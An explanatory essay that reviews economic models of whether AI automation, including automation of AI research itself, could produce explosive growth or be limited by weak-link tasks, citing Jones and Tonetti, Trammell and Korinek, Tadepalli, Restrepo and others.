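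What separates an explosion from steady growth is the strength of the feedback between ideas and automation. When the human part of the work shrinks toward zero without reaching it, Jones and Tonetti approximate that strength by

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1−σ)) / g,

where x is the share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year and g is the economy's initial growth rate, about 3 percent with population growth included. If Φ is above one, growth explodes. In the computer case x is 4 percent and Φ is about 2. In the continuation case x is 1.7 percent and Φ comes out at almost exactly one. A more precise calculation gives 0.95, at which growth creeps up over centuries toward 19 percent a year.

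The continuation case is therefore very close to the boundary of explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti's January draft put it on the explosive side. In the approximation, raising σ alone from 0.3 to 0.5 would put Φ at 1.3. Yet the January draft projected income in 2060 only 19 percent above trend, not far from the 13 percent in the March version. The predicted slow start varies much less between versions than any prediction about the long run.

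Despite weak links, Charles Jones expects on the May slides that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. In the working paper of the same title, Jones adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits but make its dangers arrive sooner, because someone can do great harm by damaging a single essential link, such as the financial system.

### Limits within research

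The simulations assume that research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models research separately, as a laboratory with a fixed budget that it can move between researchers and machines. When machines get better at some tasks, the laboratory spends the savings on others, so the larger exponent, 1/(1−σ), applies.

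Wages make up about two thirds of research spending, and machines and other inputs make up the remaining third. With σ at 0.5, infinite productivity in everything machines now do would speed up progress by a factor of (3/2)², or 2.25. This limit overstates what AI could add, since much of the non-wage money goes to microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings. If AI can do only half of the non-human work, the limit falls to 1.44.

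Larger gains require machines to take over researchers' tasks. If machines took over a quarter of these tasks, and did both these and their existing tasks infinitely well, progress could be at most four times as fast. If they took over 90 percent, the limit would be 225 times the current pace. Benjamin Jones defines transformative AI as a tenfold acceleration. To reach that, machines would have to take over about half of researchers' tasks, however intelligent the machines are. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". On these assumptions, such a country would fall short of a tenfold acceleration if more than half of researchers' work had to happen outside a computer.

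The value of 0.5 has some support from an earlier study, in which Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones estimated how researchers' contributions combine in hundreds of fields and found a median of about 0.5. But they compared teams made up of different people, and machines may combine with people differently. Fields also differ in how much of their work is thinking. Jones expects that superhuman AI could speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, while drug development and particle physics would still have to wait for experiments. These multiples all describe the initial acceleration. If φ is below one, the growth rate later falls back.

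### What early data can show

If research has weak links, AI that speeds up some stages should leave work piling up at slower ones, such as testing and checking. Scientists would then report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, but economists could not tell from those reports how strong the weak link is. A backlog grows whenever scientists think of hypotheses faster than they test them, even if testing has also sped up. Better hypotheses could also make each test more valuable. To estimate σ, economists would need to know how much faster research produced results, which can't be measured by the hours AI saves scientists. A survey of present practice also can't show how soon machines will run the tests themselves.

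Figures for the whole economy are also hard to interpret. Building data centers adds to GDP whether or not AI makes anyone more productive. The continuation case would produce small productivity gains in the first years, since in the January draft Jones and Tonetti had output only 4 percent above trend by 2040. But gains would also be small at first if firms were slow to adopt AI, or if AI were never going to matter much. The computer case is easier to test because, in the March draft, its growth starts at 4.2 percent a year and passes 6 percent by 2030. If American growth is still near its usual 2 percent then, the computer case will have been wrong about this decade, although growth could still accelerate later.

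## Whether the limit can be removed

All these limits on growth depend on some essential work staying slow. People who expect much faster growth dispute that assumption. Some think machines will soon do all essential work, or take it over so quickly that what's left hardly matters. Others think people will find substitutes for slow work, or won't need more of it as they get richer.

### Machines that do every essential task

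In a fully automated economy, scarce land and minerals would still slow growth, but perhaps not by much. Trammell and Korinek consider a case in which natural resources keep a constant 5 percent of income and machines take over everything people do. Growth is then 20 times the rate of technical progress, so technology that improves by 1 percent a year would produce 20 percent growth, compared with 1.5 percent in Zeira's model with a third of tasks automated.

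Full automation may not require a breakthrough. Trammell and Korinek argue that as long as machines that do all work can be built at some finite cost, rising wages will eventually make them profitable. Suppose a robot nurse costs ten times as much as a human nurse. If wages rise by 2 percent a year and the robot's cost stays the same, hospitals will switch after about 116 years. If the robot also gets 10 percent cheaper each year, they will switch after about 18. In this case, cost disease speeds up the automation that would end it, because it raises the cost of work whose productivity grows slowly. New kinds of jobs would not keep people essential, since a machine with every human ability could do those jobs too.

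Much of the dispute is about timing. Charles Jones thinks some work will probably stay human for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Some forecasters expect general-purpose robots to do such work by about 2030. They argue that the past pace of automation is a poor guide because AI systems now apply what they learn in one task to others, which earlier machines could not do. They think robots mainly need better hardware and more training.

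Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, gives a reason to doubt that the limit can be removed. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines need far more computation for tasks people find effortless, such as handling objects, than for tasks people find hard, such as logic. In Bara's example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as replacing an hour of cognitive work. If computing capacity grows by 22 percent a year, machines can take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92.

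The long delay comes largely from the assumed growth rate. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the computing power of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. At that pace, a ten-million-fold gap would close in 19 years instead of 81. Cost could still delay adoption after the technology works. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, cite an estimate that employing people for visual tasks computers can already do would remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automating them halved every year. But that estimate dates from 2024, when AI systems were much less general.

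Robots that build robots would also not remove the limit if consumer goods and services still required people. Trammell and Korinek show that machines could then multiply rapidly, but if σ is below one, consumption would grow only as fast as people became more productive. This is why the tasks on Jones's list matter. Parents may still want a human kindergarten teacher, even though building robots doesn't require one.

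### Automation that outruns the weak links

Growth can explode even if people always keep some essential tasks, as long as their share of the work shrinks fast enough. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several research sectors that help one another. Better software speeds up research on chips, for example, and better chips speed up research on software. The model also includes an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

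A simplified example shows why a little automation outside software can matter. Suppose σ is one, AI does all software research and 5 percent of chip research, and a 1 percent increase in AI labor eventually improves software by 0.9 percent. By itself, this loop would fade because each round adds less than the last. But the extra AI labor also raises effort in chip research by 0.05 percent. Trammell and Korinek estimate that chips have improved by about 5 percent for each 1 percent increase in research effort, so chips improve by 0.25 percent. Together, these improvements raise AI labor by 1.15 percent, so each round adds more than the last and growth explodes.

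In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. The 13 percent threshold reported by World Commerce Review comes from the same model and applies to automation across all sectors.

These results depend on the assumption that σ is one, which removes weak links. Enough machines can then make up for any shortage of human work, so automating 5 percent of chip research lets that research expand without limit. If σ is 0.5 instead, the same automation can never raise chip research by more than 11 percent, however good the machines become.

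Davidson and colleagues find that weak links do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out how fast that would have to be within AI research. In his model, a fixed number of researchers and chips do research with σ below one, and AI can do a growing share of the tasks, α, that never quite reaches 100 percent. Even with unlimited computing power, research capacity cannot exceed

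(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the researchers could do alone. This is the same formula as for shirts and lessons, and the table shows the cap for several values.

| Share of research tasks AI can do | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 times | 4 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 27 times | 100 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 720 times | 10,000 times | 134,000 times |

The cap is finite at every stage but keeps rising as automation proceeds. Progress can keep accelerating only if the cap rises faster than ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli infers the difficulty of finding ideas from how fast leading AI companies' research staff has grown, recently about 2.4-fold a year. For progress to accelerate without new staff, AI would have to take over about 45 percent of researchers' remaining tasks each year if σ is 0.3, or 28 percent if σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli prefers.

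Jones and Tonetti's condition for the whole economy has the same form, but research spending there grows by only about 3 percent a year. Automating slightly less than 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year would therefore meet the condition, so their continuation case, at 1.7 percent, is close to the boundary.

To estimate the actual pace of automation in AI research, Tadepalli uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Since 2023, the length of tasks that AI completes half the time has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of this trend to better software and estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining work. These figures imply that better software alone automates about 69 percent of the remaining tasks each year. At that rate, the tasks left to humans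 would not prevent an explosion even if σ were zero.

A shortage of computing power is more likely to prevent it. When AI learns to do more tasks, a fixed number of chips has to cover all of them. If a company has 100 researchers and chips that can do the work of 900 more, its research capacity cannot exceed that of 1,000 researchers, whatever share of tasks AI can do. AI must therefore also do more work per chip. Each doubling of cumulative research has to at least double the work a chip can do, and Tadepalli's central estimate is that each doubling multiplies that work by 2.1.

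Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Research exploded in 49 percent of the draws. The only obstacle was AI efficiency in another 37 percent and human tasks in 7 percent. He cautions against reading 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the data are weak. Estimates of efficiency progress, for example, differ by a factor of more than ten.

The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments require, which may be another weak link. The estimate for human tasks assumes that the trend on METR's 96 software and research tasks extends to much longer ones. AI could keep improving on such tasks and still do badly at choosing a research direction, where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

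Even an explosion in AI research would at first leave the weak links elsewhere in the economy in place. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if ideas remain as hard to find as they have been across the economy, automating research alone would raise long-run growth from a third of the population growth rate to only half of it. But a temporary burst of research could bring full automation of production closer. They estimate that if software matched the human brain's efficiency, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, as many as there are human researchers in the world.

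### Substitutes for slow work

Recordings are a close substitute for live music, as Baumol conceded, and they take far less of the musicians' time per listener. A 45-minute performance by four musicians for an audience of 200 takes 54 seconds of their labor per listener, while a recording of it heard by a million people takes about a hundredth of a second.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey argues that innovators will target the weak links. Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas that improves work across all tasks, but in practice companies direct research to where it is profitable. Cost disease makes weak links increasingly attractive targets. At the end of the shirts and lessons example, lessons made up 94 percent of spending, so cutting their cost by 1 percent would save 16 times as much as cutting the cost of shirts by 1 percent.

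But this incentive has existed for a long time. Slow industries took a growing share of American spending throughout the second half of the twentieth century, and cost disease persisted. Jones and Tonetti's estimates of past automation rates already include whatever inventors achieved by aiming at weak links. Coey's argument therefore holds only if AI makes such efforts more successful than before. That is possible, since AI may help scientists combine earlier work and search more efficiently, but Coey offers no estimate of the effect and acknowledges that "it takes a model to beat a model".

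Coey also suggests that AI could make people better at weak-link tasks instead of replacing them, which would raise the limit without removing it. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if people always kept some essential tasks but AI helped them improve at those tasks by 2 percent a year instead of 0.5, long-run growth would also be 2 percent.

People can also keep buying the original after a good substitute appears. Trammell and Korinek note that people still spend money on horses and sailboats, long after motor vehicles and motorboats replaced most of them. They cite Korinek's conjecture that people will still want other people for childcare, sports, the arts and religious services, even if machines can do everything. Thompson and colleagues find it hard to imagine any substitute in sports, because the audience pays to see human struggle and achievement.

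### Human work that growth does not need

Work can stay slow and human without holding back growth if people don't need more of it as they get richer. Restrepo (2025) formalizes this idea in *We Won’t be Missed*. He calls work a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work or its marginal value (how much one more unit adds to output) also grows without limit. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded. His examples of likely bottlenecks include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. He suggests that the arts and hospitality may be supplementary, and mentions live performances among the work that people may continue to do.

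To apply the definition to the quartet, suppose the number of live concerts never changes while machines produce ever more of everything else. If σ is below one, output eventually reaches a ceiling, so concerts are a bottleneck. If σ is one, output has no ceiling, but the marginal value of a concert rises in proportion to output, so concerts still count as a bottleneck. The same is true even if σ is constant and above one, because the marginal value is proportional to

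(Y/N)^(1/σ),

where Y is output and N is the number of concerts. At σ = 2, for example, a hundredfold rise in output makes one more concert ten times as valuable.

Concerts are supplementary only if the value of one more concert stays below some fixed price, however rich people become. This is plausible for most music, because someone who misses a concert can listen to a recording or spend the evening another way, and these alternatives limit what a ticket is worth. If there is such a limit, output can grow without limit while the number of concerts stays fixed.

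The exception is people who want a seat because others can't have one. Thompson and colleagues mention that Restrepo's model may not capture such positional goods. If rich people bid for a fixed number of seats, ticket prices could rise as fast as incomes forever. Concerts would then be a bottleneck under Restrepo's definition, but they would slow growth only slightly. Because the number of concerts is fixed, their share of spending stays constant when prices rise in line with incomes. If that share is 1 percent, growth is 1 percent lower, for example 9.9 percent instead of 10. Growth falls toward zero only if the cost share of the slow work approaches 100 percent.

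Restrepo concludes that machines will eventually do all bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. Output then grows at the same rate as computing power. In his basic model, wages level off at the cost of the computation that would replace the worker. The quartet's cost disease would then end, because musicians' pay would no longer have to keep up with rising wages elsewhere. Total wages would be at least as high as before the transition, but labor's share of income would approach zero.

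Growth does not explode in Restrepo's model, even when machines do all scientific research, because he takes the growth of computing power as given. In Trammell and Korinek's models, extra output can be invested in more machines, so growth can accelerate. Thompson and colleagues worry that computing power will instead grow more slowly. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018, although the chips used for AI have kept improving for longer.

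Restrepo also assumes that enough computation can replace any human work, including therapy. He argues that a machine without the human touch can compensate by being available at any hour and knowing the patient perfectly. Thompson and colleagues doubt that this holds for all work, but they point out that output can grow without limit even if machines can do only some sufficient set of tasks.

Health care and education are a more serious obstacle to removing the limit than concerts are. Restrepo's model assumes that doubling everything people have would not change how they value one good relative to another. Thompson and colleagues object that people spend a larger share of their income on health care, education and entertainment as they get richer. If people also insist on human nurses and teachers, such work could take up most of their spending and limit growth, even if they don't mind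 a shortage of string quartets.

Another possible limit is the work of checking what machines produce. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues against Restrepo that the true bottleneck is the cost of human verification, and that people will have to decide what AI should do and take responsibility for the results. Checking would limit growth if the human attention it required had to grow in step with machine output. Companies already accept much automated work after checking only a sample, but this is safe only where mistakes do little harm or are easy to detect.
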